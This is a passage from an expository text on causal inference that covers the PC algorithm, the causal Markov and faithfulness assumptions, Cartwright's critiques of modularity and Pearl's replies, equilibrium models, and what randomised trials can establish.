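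3. Look for two unlinked variables that both have a link to a third. If they became independent without our holding the third fixed, the third is a collider, so draw both arrows into it.
4. Give a direction to any remaining link if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop.

The second step removes the link between battery and fuel, and the third draws battery → starting ← fuel. The two remaining links could otherwise form a chain in either direction, or a graph in which starting affects both battery and fuel. Any of these would normally make battery and fuel associated overall and independent among cars that don't start, which is the reverse of what the records show. The statistician has learned the direction of two arrows without knowing anything about cars, but she has to assume that there are no hidden common causes. Without that assumption, she can conclude only that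 starting doesn't affect the battery or the fuel.

The insurance example is less fortunate. Owning a policy goes with a long life, but not among people with the same habits. The two graphs we compared earlier both fit this pattern, and so does a third:

policy ← habits → long life
policy → habits → long life
policy ← habits ← long life

The data rule out only the graph in which habits are a collider.

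Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) explain in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Graphs in the same class have the same links and the same colliders between unlinked variables. A method that relies on independences can at best find the right class. If all three variables in a graph are linked to each other, as with gender, drug and recovery, the class contains six graphs.

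### The two assumptions

The reasoning about the cars relied on two assumptions. Both apply to a graph without loops that includes every common cause of its variables.

- **Causal Markov condition:** given its direct causes, each variable is independent of every variable that it does not affect, directly or indirectly.
- **Faithfulness:** the only independences in the probabilities are those that the causal Markov condition implies for the graph.

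The causal Markov condition is equivalent to a formula for the probability of any combination of values, where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of vᵢ:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁|pa₁) × … × P(vₙ|paₙ)

The causal Markov condition lets us infer a causal connection from an association, and faithfulness lets us infer from an independence that there is no connection. The algorithm needs both because it keeps some links and removes others.

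*Should Causal Models always be Markovian?* traces the condition to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who argued in 1956 that a common cause "screens off" its effects from each other. Among days with the same air pressure, for example, the barometer reading should not help us predict storms. In Pearl's theory, the condition provably holds for any structural causal model that has no loops and whose outside factors are independent of each other. Anyone who denies that the condition holds for some system must therefore also deny that such a model describes it.

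### The chemical factory

Cartwright, in *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, argues that the causal Markov condition fails for some systems. Her best-known counterexample is a factory whose process yields a chemical in 80% of runs and a pollutant in exactly those runs. The process is the only cause of both, and neither affects the other.

The causal Markov condition implies that the chemical and the pollutant are independent given that the process is running. They should then occur together in 64% of runs (0.8 × 0.8), but they occur together in 80%.

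The factory's records also fit a chain in which the process causes the chemical and the chemical causes the pollutant. A manager who trusted that graph might try to prevent the pollution by removing the chemical as soon as it appeared, but this would not reduce the pollution.

The usual reply is that Cartwright has described the process too coarsely. Perhaps a reaction inside the factory produces both substances when it occurs, and neither is produced otherwise. If we hold fixed whether the reaction occurs, neither substance varies, so the two are no longer correlated and the condition holds again. Cartwright answers that her factory contains no such intermediate event, and that the process itself produces both substances or neither by chance.

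The reply is plausible for real factories, since there is usually some finer detail to find. But it can't be a general law of nature unless it also covers quantum physics. Two entangled photons from one source can give matching results at distant detectors, and experiments have ruled out any ordinary hidden factor at the source that would explain the match. The reply also doesn't help someone working with existing records. If nobody recorded whether the reaction fired, the condition fails for the variables she has, even if it would hold for a fuller set.

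Pearl's framework can still represent the factory if we let the equations for the chemical and the pollutant share an outside factor, as we would for a hidden common cause. The model then correctly implies that removing the chemical would not affect the pollutant. However, the statistician has to know to allow for shared factors, and once she does, she can infer fewer arrows.

Selection bias also breaks the condition. In the painkiller trial, the drug had no effect on survival, but the two were associated among patients who came to the follow-up appointment. Someone who applied the causal Markov condition to those patients would infer a causal connection that doesn't exist.

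Adding "unless there is selection bias" to the condition may not help. Cartwright (2010), in *Reply To Steel And Pearl*, thinks it may be impossible to define selection bias in a usable way without already knowing the part of the causal structure we are trying to discover. To see the bias at the follow-up, for example, we would have to know that the drug affects who attends.

### When influences cancel

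Faithfulness fails when a cause affects an outcome in two ways that cancel. The standard example comes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot. But pregnancy can also cause thrombosis, and the pills prevent pregnancy. Here are some invented figures in which the two influences cancel exactly:

| | Not pregnant | Of these, thrombosis | Pregnant | Of these, thrombosis | All women | Of these, thrombosis |
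| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pill | 900 | 27 (3%) | 100 | 8 (8%) | 1,000 | 35 (3.5%) |
| No pill | 500 | 5 (1%) | 500 | 30 (6%) | 1,000 | 35 (3.5%) |

Since the pill and thrombosis are independent overall, the PC algorithm removes the link between them. Both still have a link to pregnancy, and holding pregnancy fixed makes them associated, so the algorithm treats pregnancy as a collider:

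pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis

This graph leaves out the pill's direct effect and makes thrombosis a cause of pregnancy. If the women are otherwise alike, giving everyone the pill would leave the overall rate of thrombosis unchanged. But for a woman who wouldn't become pregnant even without it, the pill triples the risk, from 1% to 3%.

In a house with a thermostat, the effects of the weather and the heating on indoor temperature cancel by design. The thermostat makes the boiler burn more fuel on colder days, so the indoor temperature hardly changes. Records would show almost no association between indoor temperature and either the weather or the fuel burned, although both affect it.

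### Is cancellation rare?

Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. In the pill example, changing any one of the risks slightly would make the association reappear. Models with exact cancellation have measure zero, like the exceptions to the hierarchy theorem. This defence is weak for systems that adjust one influence to offset another, such as thermostats and other devices built to keep a quantity steady, or living bodies, which regulate their own temperature. It is more convincing for systems without such adjustment.

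Even then, the argument applies only to exact cancellation. With a limited number of records, a very weak association looks the same as none, so a near-cancellation can mislead an algorithm just as badly. Uhler and colleagues calculated how common near-cancellations are in linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. With three variables, the equations are:

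X₁ ← ε₁
X₂ ← aX₁ + ε₂
X₃ ← bX₁ + cX₂ + ε₃

The covariance of X₁ and X₃, which measures how much they vary together, is b + ac. It is zero if the direct influence b exactly cancels the indirect influence ac, and close to zero for many other combinations of weights.

They drew the weights at random between −1 and 1 and counted the models in which at least one expected dependence had a correlation below a threshold. Among graphs with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, the share was about 70% for a threshold of 0.001, 90% for 0.01 and nearly 100% for 0.1. In n records, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n between unrelated variables, so these thresholds correspond roughly to a million, ten thousand and a hundred records.

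Some of the failures come from weak effects and not from cancellation. In a tree, where only one path joins any two variables, nothing can cancel. But the share of models with a dependence below the threshold λ is still at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1)

where p is the number of variables. With 101 variables and a threshold of 0.01, that is 63%. Missing a tiny effect may not matter much, so Uhler and colleagues repeated the exercise with only large weights. This greatly reduced the failures in trees but made little difference in dense graphs, which have many paths along which large effects can cancel.

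The percentages depend on how the weights are drawn, and real weights may not be spread evenly between −1 and 1. More weights near zero would make failures more common, and more weights near the extremes would make them rarer. One missed dependence also does not make the whole graph wrong, though in the pill example it was enough to reverse an arrow. The results still undermine the defence that cancellation is too rare to worry about, because that defence assumed that the weights were spread smoothly, and near-cancellation is common under the same assumption.

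If we know that X₁ comes before X₂ and X₂ before X₃, we can test each arrow directly by holding the other earlier variables fixed, so we no longer need faithfulness. In the pill example, comparing women with the same pregnancy status reveals the pill's extra risk of two percentage points.

### Hausman and Woodward's argument

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward tried to show that the causal Markov condition is more than a convenient assumption. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that nobody can give it up without also giving up the view that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. They start from modularity, the assumption that one causal mechanism can change while the others stay as they were. In outline, the argument is:

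1. If X does not affect Y, an intervention on X leaves the probabilities of Y unchanged.
2. If X still varies when we hold its direct causes fixed, something outside the graph must be changing X and nothing else, which amounts to an intervention on X.
3. So if Y varies with X in these circumstances, X affects Y.
4. Therefore, if X does not affect Y, the two are independent given the direct causes of X.

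The conclusion is the causal Markov condition. The factory shows where the argument can fail. Pouring the chemical into its tank by hand doesn't produce any pollutant, so the factory satisfies the first premise. But it violates the second, because while the process is running, the same chance event determines both whether the chemical appears and whether the pollutant does.

Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, calls the proof invalid and adds two further objections. First, the premise is that a relation is causal if it passes a particular kind of test, not that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. Second, we can have the kind of testability that Hausman and Woodward want without the causal Markov condition. In the factory, for instance, we can find out whether the chemical causes the pollutant by adding some and watching what happens.

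Cartwright (2007), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*, does accept the other main thesis of their 1999 paper, that an equation which still holds when we intervene on its causes states a true causal law. She considers this a valuable test.

Daniel Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, also found the argument invalid and its conclusion weaker than the full condition. He thinks a revised version of modularity would make the argument valid, but doubts that the result would tell us much about why the condition holds.

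*Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 2004) had by then acknowledged gaps in the original argument and rebuilt it. A companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), argues that violations of the condition would conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously. That expectation is a good reason to look for a hidden cause when two variables stay correlated, but it doesn't prove that there is one. The correlation in Cartwright's factory doesn't arise spontaneously, since it comes from a process that makes two things at once.

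### How well discovery methods work

One chapter of Cartwright's book is about Bayes nets, the graphs with probabilities on which these methods rely. She objects only to the belief that they apply everywhere. On her view, someone who uses a discovery method needs reasons to think that the system has no chance by-products, no selection and no cancelling influences. Those reasons have to come mostly from outside the data.

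We can test these methods by running them on systems whose graphs we already know. *CAUSAL3D* (2025) used data from graphs with two to five variables to test seven established methods and one based on a language model. Even at this small scale, accuracy generally fell as the number of variables rose.

In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 1,200 structural causal models, of which 1,000 are random, 100 represent everyday operational processes and 100 use scientific formulas. No method did best on every kind, and success on random models did not reliably carry over to the others or to real data. One reason is that simulated data can contain accidental clues to the causal order. In many simulators, variables later in the order vary more, so a method can recover much of the order just by sorting variables by variance. Some newer methods are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers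 of simulated systems, so a high score may also reflect a resemblance between the training and test systems.

Causal discovery is harder on real data. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, followed 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters. They recorded 71 kinds of corporate action, such as a change of personnel, and 11 items from the companies' accounts. Three annotators who had not seen the data judged which actions directly affect which items. The benchmark measures how often a method ranks an item that they judged an action to affect directly above one that they did not, for the same action, so guessing scores 0.5.

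The discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700, even though the researchers had chosen the settings that gave each its best result. A simple correlation between each action and later changes in each item scored 0.824, largely because some items respond to many actions. When the researchers compared different actions for the same item, the correlation's score fell to 0.643, but no discovery method scored above 0.579.

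These scores don't show that the methods are useless. The annotators' graph may contain errors, since they agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. Many of the actions are also rare, and 132 of the direct pairs had too few cases to detect a small effect reliably. Two of the methods needed so much computation that the researchers had to use restricted versions.

Another of their tests comes closer to the causal Markov condition itself. If the condition holds and the graph is right, holding an item's direct causes fixed should remove its association with actions that affect it only indirectly or not at all. Jonnalagedda and colleagues did this for items such as income and cash flow, using the direct causes the annotators had listed. Most associations that should have vanished remained, while many real effects became harder to see. A simple comparison of companies that took an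 action with those that did not scored 0.647 before this step and 0.533 after it. A single hidden common cause could explain the surviving associations only if it were about 11 times as strong as company size.

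## Modularity: can one mechanism be changed and the rest left alone?

Hausman and Woodward based their argument for the causal Markov condition on modularity, and Pearl's do-operator relies on it too, because do(x) describes a real action only if the action leaves the other mechanisms as they were. For a model with inside variables V₁, …, Vₙ, modularity means that for each variable Vᵢ and each value v it can take, there could be a system in which:

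Vᵢ ← v
Vⱼ ← fⱼ(paⱼ, u), as before, for every other variable Vⱼ
P(U) is as before

Modularity is easy to believe in the hospital example, because an official could decide who gets the drug without changing how the disease causes the symptom or what the drug does in the body. Cartwright accepts that some systems are modular, but she objects to the claim that all causal systems are, which she attributes to Pearl, Hausman, Woodward and several economists. Woodward's *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) even makes modularity part of the definition of a mechanism.

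Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, describes two ways a system could be modular. In the first, which Pearl assumes, each law can be replaced while the others stay the same. In the second, each effect has a cause of its own, which we could use to give that effect any value without changing anything except the effect and its consequences. The paper is mostly about whether effects have such causes.

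### Toasters, bombs and carburettors

In the toaster she describes, heat makes a sensor expand until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. An electromagnet then pulls back a catch and releases a lever. The lever pushes the toast rack and also breaks the circuit:

circuit breaks ← lever → rack

In Cartwright's toaster example, a bolt fixes the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster is intact. The lever still causes the rack to move, so Cartwright concludes that there can be causation without modularity.

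Hausman argues in defence that the complete cause of anything includes many helping conditions, and two effects rarely share them all. The bolt, for example, helps to move the rack but has nothing to do with the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of the design that makes the toaster's laws hold, not one of the causes at work inside it. The bolt is always there in toasters built to that design, so we can't vary it to test anything.

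The toaster is less of a problem for Pearl. Someone could unbolt the rack and clamp it in place, and the lever would still break the circuit. That replaces the law for the rack and leaves the law for the circuit alone, which is all do(rack) requires. Cartwright could object that this is no longer the same toaster, but Pearl's altered model is meant to describe the toaster after the change.

Her next example is a device that works only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one part without affecting all of them. If causation requires modularity, she says, either nobody could build such a device or the steps inside it only look like causes and effects. It would also follow that nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse. These cases count against anyone who thinks a cause must be something people can manipulate. They matter less if modularity only requires that a law could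 have been different, since a seal stops people from reaching the parts but doesn't make the laws governing them depend on each other.

In a carburettor, the laws are tied together. Cartwright, in *Causation*, writes down the laws for the amount of petrol in the chamber, roughly as follows:

petrol in chamber ← f(airflow; α) × pumped petrol + α′ × petrol from the tube
airflow ← g(air pressure; β)
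petrol from the tube ← h(petrol in the tube, air pressure; γ)
air pressure ← j(suction of the pistons, throttle; σ)

The coefficients α, α′, β, γ and σ all depend on the shape of the chamber. A separate part for each law would waste space and material, so engineers look for one shape that produces all the laws they need. Reshaping the chamber to change one law changes the others too. For instance, a driver who wants more acceleration might widen the narrow air passage to let more petrol through. But the air pressure in the passage would then drop less, so the air would suck less petrol out of the nozzle, and the car would probably accelerate less.

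### Is modularity needed to test causes?

One reason to want modularity is that it makes causes easy to test. Suppose a factor U affects X with strength b, and we want to know the strength c with which X affects Y. If U also affects Y by other routes, with a total strength of d, then raising U by one unit gives:

change in Y = bc + d

If U is a private cause of X, d is zero and we can divide the change by b to find c. But Cartwright points out that zero is just one of the values d could have. To find c we have to know d, and we can subtract any known value.

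Medical researchers do this with the placebo effect. Taking a pill can help patients through the medicine in it and by making them feel cared for. Researchers give the control group a dummy pill, rather than looking for a way to deliver the medicine with no psychological effect. If 60% recover with the real pill, 45% with the dummy and 40% with nothing, the medicine accounts for 15 of the 20 extra percentage points.

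This shows that we can test a cause even when we can't change it on its own. However, the subtraction assumes the medicine adds 15 points whatever the patient expects. If the medicine worked only in patients who felt cared for, 15 points would be the wrong figure for anyone who took it unknowingly. So the method still treats the two routes as separate mechanisms.

### Policies are not precise changes

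Cartwright's other objection, that real actions rarely change only one thing, applies even to modular systems. In a passage of her 2007 book that Pearl quotes, she disputes his axiom that forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. For example, a school that makes homework compulsory may annoy the pupils who were already doing it.

Cartwright adds in *Causality, Invariance, and Policy* that real policies often change the principles by which causes operate. John Stuart Mill made a similar point about women. He admitted that putting them in authority might not turn out well under the arrangements of his time, but he expected this to change once they had education and opportunity.

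Some economists define causes by what people can actually do. For Kevin Hoover, as Cartwright reads him, x causes y if anything we can do to affect x also affects y, but not the reverse. Imagine a machine with two handles, α and β, in which x and y are the positions of two parts:

α → z → x
z → y ← β

We can move x only with the first handle, which also moves y, but we can move y alone with the second handle. So x causes y by Hoover's definition, even though x has no effect on y. Cartwright sees a trade-off between Pearl and Woodward's accounts, which connect real causes with unrealistic manipulations, and Hoover's, which relies on realistic manipulations but may count relations that aren't causal.

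She then asks what causal knowledge is for. As long as we use only the first handle, the correlation between x and y predicts y well. A correlation that broke down under some policy would be useless, but so would a causal law that did. Whether a relation is stable seems to matter more for prediction than whether it is causal.

This underrates causal knowledge. If someone found a way to grip x directly, y would stay where it was. A person with the graph would know this beforehand, while a person who had only seen x and y move together would expect y to move too. The graph helps us work out which actions would break a relation, though it doesn't guarantee that any relation is stable.

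### Pearl's replies

Pearl (2007) responded to Cartwright's book in a blog post, *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*. He first argued that replacing an equation is a step in a calculation, which nobody has to be able to carry out physically. For example, a government can ban cigarette advertising, but no law or campaign available today can stop people smoking. We can still define the effect of smoking on cancer, and we may be able to measure it indirectly.

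Suppose a ban in randomly chosen towns cuts smoking from 30% of people to 20%, and lung cancer later falls from 3.5% to 3%. If advertising affects cancer only through smoking, and smoking raises everyone's risk by the same amount, that amount is:

(3.5% − 3%) / (30% − 20%) = 5 percentage points

Nobody in this invented experiment forced anyone to quit. Pearl compares such ideal quantities to negative numbers, which don't exist in isolation but are useful for reasoning about positive ones.

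This deals with the sealed bomb, but if do(x) need not match any possible change, being able to calculate its effect is no evidence that the answer is true of anything. The advertising experiment supplies that evidence only because of the two assumptions about how smoking and advertising work.

Pearl's answer to the carburettor is that overruling an equation is different from altering its parameters. Two falling objects have accelerations a₁ and a₂, both set by gravity:

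a₁ = g
a₂ = g

Nobody can change g for one object and not the other. But we can catch the first object, which adds an upward force that cancels its weight. Its acceleration is then zero, while the second object keeps falling. Similarly, Pearl says, an engineer could install a flow regulator to fix the amount of petrol leaving the tube without reshaping the chamber. To test whether employers discriminate by gender, researchers can change what employers believe about an applicant's gender without changing the applicant. Pearl said he had yet to see an economic system that was not modular in this sense.

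Cartwright showed that no one can redesign one of the carburettor's laws alone, but do(x) only requires us to override one. That seems possible without changing the other laws, as long as the regulator doesn't disturb the air pressure. Her argument still matters to a manufacturer who wants to sell a different carburettor, because reshaping the chamber is a redesign.

Pearl's third reply is that we can analyse a messy policy as a combination of ideal changes. Take the invented population in which smokers exercised more than other people, and 19% of people had heart disease. If everyone stopped smoking and nothing else changed, the rate would fall:

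0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 30% = 16.25%

Now suppose that a campaign gets everyone to stop smoking, but the share who exercise falls from 55% to 30%. We change both variables in the model and get:

0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 30% = 22.5%

The calculation shows why the campaign makes things worse, so Cartwright's point that policies have side effects is no reason to abandon the do-operator. But somebody has to find out that exercise will fall, and by how much. The calculation also assumes that the risks of 5% and 30% will stay the same during the campaign.

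### The Phillips curve

In her 2010 reply in *Economics and Philosophy*, Cartwright denied having said that a counterfactual must be about a change to a single variable, and apologised if she had given that impression.

One of Cartwright's examples was a policy that destroys the law it relies on. The Phillips curve describes how unemployment in many countries used to be lower when inflation was higher, so a government might hope to create jobs by letting inflation rise. In the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas explained why this could fail, in an argument now called the Lucas critique.

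When a business sees the price of its product go up, it can't immediately tell whether customers want more of that product or all prices are rising. It should produce more in the first case but not in the second. A simplified version of Lucas's equation for output y is:

y ← normal output + θγ(p − pᵉ)

Here p is the general price level, pᵉ is the level businesses expected, and γ is how strongly they respond when they think their own product has become more valuable. The coefficient θ is the share of a surprise that they put down to their own product:

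θ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² measures how much the prices of individual products vary and σ² measures how much the general price level varies. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, θ is 0.8. Suppose a government now tries to raise output with repeated bursts of inflation, and σ² rises to 16. Then θ falls to 0.2, and each surprise raises output by only a quarter as much as before. If inflation is steady instead, businesses come to expect it, and it has no effect on output at all.

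In Pearl's method, we put a new value of p into the equation and keep θ unchanged. Cartwright objects that, according to Lucas, a government cannot do this in the long run. The equation may be a correct causal law for the period before the policy, but businesses will change their behaviour in response to the policy. People can similarly make a prediction inaccurate by acting on it.

Pearl can extend the model by adding the formula for θ and an arrow from the policy to σ². Replacing the equation for the policy then gives the right answer, so Pearl's framework can represent such a policy. Lucas similarly recommended modelling the aims and constraints behind people's behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. But if σ² had never changed, the government's records would have contained no sign that θ could change, and someone would have had to work this out from a theory of how businesses think.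 Cartwright is right that, in practice, the government couldn't have trusted its old equation.

Daniel Steel took a position between theirs in *Cartwright on Causality* (2010), a review of the book in the same symposium. As Cartwright understands him, he agrees that a relation can be causal without meeting the conditions for this kind of manipulation. On that view, the link between causation and manipulation needs evidence for each kind of system, because it is not true by definition. This view fits the examples above better than the stronger claim that modularity always holds, or the claim in the title of Cartwright's 2001 paper that it generally fails. We can learn from a few machines that modularity sometimes fails, but not how often.

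### One kind of causation or many?

Cartwright also argues for causal pluralism, the broader view that causal laws have no interesting feature common to all of them. In *Causation* she reviews six theories of what makes a law causal, including Pearl's, and finds that each works well for the examples its supporters favour but fails on those favoured by supporters of its rivals. In her view, nature contains more specific activities, such as pistons compressing air, the sun attracting planets, and low pressure sucking petrol from a nozzle. The word "cause" covers all of these but leaves out most of what we know about them.

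Pluralism also means that we can ask different causal questions about the same system and get different answers. In the machine with two handles, x does not act on y, but we can move y by doing something that moves x. Cartwright thinks that whether to call x a cause of y depends on what we need a cause for.

Pearl (2010), in *An Open Letter from Judea Pearl to Nancy Cartwright*, described himself as a "devout mono-theist" about causation. He accepted that there are many sorts of cause, such as direct and indirect, or necessary and sufficient, but said he had seen them all defined within structural causal models. He asked Cartwright for one problem that his models could not express and answer. It should have no more than ten variables and state the agent's assumptions about the world, the agent's data and the question to be answered. He promised to convert to pluralism and help her convert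 others if she succeeded.

To meet the challenge, Cartwright needs a system for which a structural causal model gives the wrong answer or none. The machine with two handles isn't such a system, because we can answer both questions from its graph.

### Systems in equilibrium

A gas in a cylinder is a good candidate. A piston with a weight on it rests on the gas, and we ignore the pressure of the air outside. When the piston is at rest, the pressure P of the gas has to support the weight, and the volume V follows from the gas law, PV = nRT, where T is the temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. As structural equations:

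P ← weight / area of the piston
V ← nRT / P

Suppose the pressure is 2 atmospheres, the volume is 1 litre and the temperature is 300 kelvin. The model correctly predicts that heating the gas to 600 kelvin will double the volume and leave the pressure unchanged.

Following the format of Pearl's letter, suppose an agent knows these equations, has plenty of data that fit them, and wants to know what the pressure will be if she clamps the piston and then heats the gas. We replace the equation for V with V = 1 litre and keep the equation for P, so the model predicts 2 atmospheres. The real pressure would be 4 atmospheres, which could burst the cylinder. Clamping the piston also stops the equation for P from applying, because the gas and the weight no longer have to balance. This is a failure of modularity in Pearl's sense. Denver Dash, a computer scientist, used a case of this kind in 2005 to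 show that changing an equilibrium model can give a different result from changing the real system and letting it settle.

Pearl can reply that the model left out time. Between one resting state and the next, the volume at each moment determines the pressure, and any imbalance between the pressure and the weight makes the piston move. When the model includes these steps, clamping the piston replaces only the law for its motion, and the model predicts 4 atmospheres. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, likewise argues that in physical systems where influences take time to spread, feedback loops disappear once we include time.

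Kalinin thinks the gas law alone is not enough to predict the effect of an intervention. It has no arrows, so do(T = 600) has no definite result. In a rigid tank, doubling the temperature doubles the pressure, while under a free piston it doubles the volume. Similarly, supply and demand jointly determine price and quantity. He proposes storing such laws without arrows and adding the arrows only when someone intervenes. That person must specify which variable they will set and which will respond.

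Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, prove that a common type of chemical reaction defeats structural causal models of its resting state. An enzyme E binds to a substance S to form a complex C, which either falls apart again or releases a product P and frees the enzyme. More S flows in at a constant rate, and P flows out. With the reaction rates that Blom and colleagues use in their simulation, the concentrations settle where:

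S = (0.4 + 0.3C) / E
E = 1.4C / S
C = SE / 1.4
P = 2.2C

Each equation comes from the requirement that one of the concentrations has stopped changing. But the equations have many solutions, and which one occurs depends on how much enzyme there was at the start, counting both free enzyme and enzyme in the complex:

| Enzyme at the start | S | E | C | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
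| 2 | 0.31 | 1.64 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The proof shows why we can't solve this by putting the starting amount into one of the equations. If an experimenter holds any three of the concentrations fixed, the remaining one settles at the value given by its equation above, whatever the starting amounts were. A structural causal model that gets these four experiments right must therefore contain exactly these four equations. But then it can't predict where the reaction will settle if nobody interferes, so no structural causal model of the four final concentrations gets everything right, even with feedback loops.

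The missing fact is that the total amount of enzyme, E + C, stays constant unless someone sets E or C. In a structural causal model, each equation belongs to one variable and stops applying only when someone sets that variable, but the law about the total belongs to both E and C. Blom and colleagues therefore propose causal constraints models, which list each relation together with the interventions under which it holds. They admit that these models don't yet have graphs as easy to read as Pearl's.

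The enzyme reaction has only four variables, so it comes close to what Pearl asked for. He could again avoid the problem by modelling the concentrations over time, since the theorem applies only to the final ones. But a chemist who has measured only the final concentrations may not be able to build that model. These cases support Cartwright's claim that the right form for a causal model depends on the system and on what we want to know. They give less support to her claim that there are many kinds of causation, because Blom and colleagues cover both kinds of system with a single, more general framework.

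### Variables that can change in more than one way

A variable may also be too coarse for do(x) to have a definite meaning. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discussed the example of cholesterol in 2004. Researchers once studied the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, but the total is the sum of two main kinds, LDL and HDL. LDL goes with a higher risk of heart disease and HDL with a lower one. For illustration, suppose both relations are causal, and that 10 extra units of LDL add one percentage point to a person's risk while 10 extra units of HDL take away two. Here are two ways of lowering the total from 200 to 180:

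| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 150 | 50 | 200 | 10% |
| Lower LDL | 130 | 50 | 180 | 8% |
| Lower HDL | 150 | 30 | 180 | 14% |

The effect of do(total = 180) could be good or bad. Total cholesterol has no mechanism of its own that we could replace, because it is just the sum of LDL and HDL. If we include LDL and HDL as separate variables, Pearl's framework handles the example easily. But researchers who measured only the total might not know anything was wrong, and their model would give them a single number for its effect.

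Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman made a similar argument in 2008 about obesity, discussed earlier as a problem case for potential outcomes. Exercise can affect lifespan differently from eating less, even if both lead to the same weight. Comparing the death rates of heavier and lighter people doesn't show the effect of either method. A trial would show the effect of only the method it used.

Pearl replied in 2018 that the effect of obesity is still a meaningful quantity. Drinking less soda, for example, might lengthen people's lives partly by reducing their weight and partly in other ways, and it makes sense to ask how much of the gain is due to weight. He gave the same reply about smoking and advertising. The reply works for obesity if excess fat harms the body in the same way however a person gains or loses it. If the harm depends on where the fat is, or on how much muscle the person loses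 with it, "weight" has the same problem as total cholesterol.

In his 2019 review of *The Book of Why*, by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, Andrew Gelman doubts that the do-operator "makes sense as a general construct". The cholesterol example doesn't support so broad a doubt, since do(LDL) may be well defined, but it does support Cartwright's demand that anyone who wants to use a causal claim first find out what their action will change. A doctor who wants a patient to live longer has to recommend a particular diet, drug or exercise programme, and she can't choose between them by knowing only the effect of weight.

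## Capacities, support factors and transport: from "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Even a precisely defined action can have different effects in different places. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a nutrition programme taught mothers how to feed their children well on little money and provided extra food and health care. It covered rural areas of the worst-nourished districts, home to about 9 million people. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators attributed half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes there.

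Bangladesh then set up a programme on the same model. After six years, the charity Save the Children UK found that malnutrition was as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it, although carers in the programme's areas knew more about nutrition. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, asks why anyone had expected it to succeed. She separates three claims that people often run together:

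- It works somewhere.
- It works in general.
- It will work for us.

A good trial can establish the first claim, but a government choosing a policy needs the third. People often get from the first to the third by assuming the second, which needs its own evidence. Cartwright finds all three mixed in one sentence by the economists Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer about the benefits of knowing which programmes work.

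### Support factors

To show what a trial can establish, Cartwright supposes that an equation of this form produces the outcome Y:

Y ← a + bX + W

X is the policy, b is how much a unit of X adds, W is the combined contribution of other causes, and a is a baseline. The values of a, b and W can differ from person to person. If X is 1 for people who get the policy and 0 for everyone else, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is:

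(difference in average a) + (average b among the treated) + (difference in average W)

In an ideal trial, who gets the policy is unrelated to a, b and W. The first and last terms are then zero, and the treated have the same average b as everyone else in the trial. So the trial measures the average of b.

A person's b depends on support factors, the other things that must be present for X to have its effect. A television left on can burn a house down, but only with something like faulty wiring and flammable material. Most policies, like the television, are what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called INUS conditions, meaning that each is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a set of conditions that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect.

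Suppose free tutoring raises a child's test score by 10 points if the child has a quiet place to study, and otherwise does nothing. In a town where 80% of children have a quiet place, a trial will find an average effect of 8 points. In a town where 20% do, the average effect will be 2 points. Both results are correct, although each child gains either 10 points or nothing.

The United States Department of Education has advised schools to look for successful trials in settings similar to their own. Cartwright thinks this advice is hard to put into practice and usually bad. Barring coincidence, two places will have the same average effect only if every combination of support factors is equally common in both. Copying the trial's mix of support factors is also the wrong aim. The second town would do better to find quiet rooms for its children, because tutoring would then add 10 points for each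 of them.

Effects vary widely in practice. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, cite 29 estimates of how school attendance changes when governments pay parents to send their children to school. The estimates range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, and all but four are positive.

### What randomisation secures

Deaton and Cartwright also argue that people expect too much of randomisation within the trial itself. The difference in average outcome between the two groups is the average effect among the treated plus an error, which comes from any imbalance in the other causes. Randomisation makes this error zero on average over many imaginary repetitions of the trial, but not necessarily in the one trial that researchers run. In their reply to critics, *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), Deaton and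 Cartwright compare this to an archer whose aim is unbiased but who never hits the target, because half her shots land two feet to the left and half two feet to the right.

The number of people a trial needs to keep this error small depends on the other causes of the outcome. The human genome has three billion base pairs, and an imbalance in just one of them could spoil the result if it strongly affects the outcome. Differences between the groups can also arise after random assignment, for example if patients find out which treatment they are getting.

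Deaton and Cartwright argue that the real value of randomisation is that it lets researchers calculate how large the error from chance is likely to be. That calculation can still go wrong when a few people benefit enormously. Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials of such a treatment, with an average effect of zero in the population. Standard tests wrongly detected an average effect in 14% of trials with 25 people in each group, and in 6% of trials with 500.

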